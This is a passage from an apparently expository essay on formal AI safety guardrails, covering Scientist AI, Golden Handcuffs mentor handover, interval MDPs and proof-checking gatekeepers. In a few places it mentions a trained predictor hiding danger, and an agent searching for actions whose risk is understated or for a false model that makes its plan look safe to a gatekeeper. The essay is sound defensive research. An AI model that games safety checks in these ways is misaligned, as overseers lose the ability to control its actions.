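*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and others, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements about the world and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for it. The guardrail in that paper withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. It uses the averaged probability, with a safety margin, instead of the cautious maximum.

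Their main theorem addresses one kind of approximation error, in which training produces a predictor that hides danger. They sort possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$. For example, if $R = 10^{-9}$ and $C = 1{,}000$, this probability is at most $10^{-6}$.

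The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example of a mental-health chatbot, harm requires the guardrail to miss danger 10,000 times. If each miss had probability 0.01 and the misses were independent, the probability of them all happening would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all the misses, the probability could be close to 0.01. They argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly, and that experiments could refute a claim that $R$ is small but not certify it.

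The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than the real world, so a predictor that ignores a hazard doesn't count as dangerous if the data give no sign of that hazard. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They still have to assume that a correct model has positive prior weight, which they justify by allowing any model that language, mathematics or computer code can express. This makes it less likely that the correct model is missing, but its prior weight may be tiny.

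*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) shows that averaging can also produce caution. Real rewards in its setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive $-L$, a very large loss. Once the agent consistently gets high rewards, a novel plan can add little and could risk that loss. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls to $-1$. If $L$ is 999 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger the handover.

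They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor nearly all the time, although it consults mentors less and less. They also prove that if a simple enough rule can describe a kind of event, the agent's own reward-seeking never causes it before a mentor has. This is progress on overcaution, but the agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly. The results also again require the true environment to have some weight.

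Tests of simpler guardrails are less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over language-model agents did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the strictest use of predictions could reduce the number of completed tasks and greatly increase computing time. These guardrails don't compute a posterior over theories, so the result is evidence about current predictors, not the theorems.

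### Cautious theories and ranges

An interval MDP also gives a worst case over many models, but its probability ranges come from confidence intervals and need no prior. Each range includes every value between its end points, so a range from 0.1 to 0.9 includes the fair coin's 0.5, which neither biased theory did. Robust value iteration handles all these models at once, whereas computing the cautious maximum may require examining each theory separately.

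However, the ranges vary only the probabilities within one model structure. Changing the range for the chance of a fault can't turn the first deployment model into the broken-change model, because one has a variable that the other lacks. A list of theories can include both models. It also keeps each theory fixed, whereas an interval MDP allows a coin's bias to change between tosses, which loosens the bound.

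One can also average over the parameters of a single model structure. *Probabilistic verification of partially observable dynamical systems* (2014) checks time-limited requirements on models whose parameters follow a posterior. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) uses the formulas from parametric model checking to turn observations of a whole system into prior knowledge about its transition probabilities.

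One could treat each structure as an interval MDP and prove a bound for each. Ordinary Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to weight these bounds, because an interval MDP gives the data a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to update such imprecise hypotheses and act on the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a first working agent of this kind, which so far handles only simple decisions without changing states. The agent's worst-case losses relative to the best choice were lower than those of ordinary learning agents.

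### Proofs or posteriors

Those who want proofs have good reason to distrust estimates. A posterior can be almost certain and wrong, as in the example of the missing disaster, and you can't tell this from the number alone. No small program can check a prior. A capable agent may also search for actions whose risk the estimate understates. A bound that holds for every policy already accounts for such a search within the model.

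Those who want a posterior have an equally good reason to distrust a proof on its own. A gatekeeper that accepts any plan with a proved bound below 0.02 in effect estimates the chance of a false model as zero, which is too low. If the agent can write both the model and the plan, it may search for a false model in which its plan looks safe.

A gatekeeper can combine proved bounds with uncertainty about the model by requiring a proof in every model that remains plausible. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.02 and the agent proposes to deploy at once and roll back. The plan passes in the first model, where the risk is 1/91, but fails in the broken-change model, where the risk is 0.1, so the gatekeeper refuses it. The team can use the disagreement between the models to decide what to test. If a failed change succeeds on a retry in a realistic test environment, that result rules out the broken-change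 model, and the original proof is enough to approve the plan unless a third model is still plausible.
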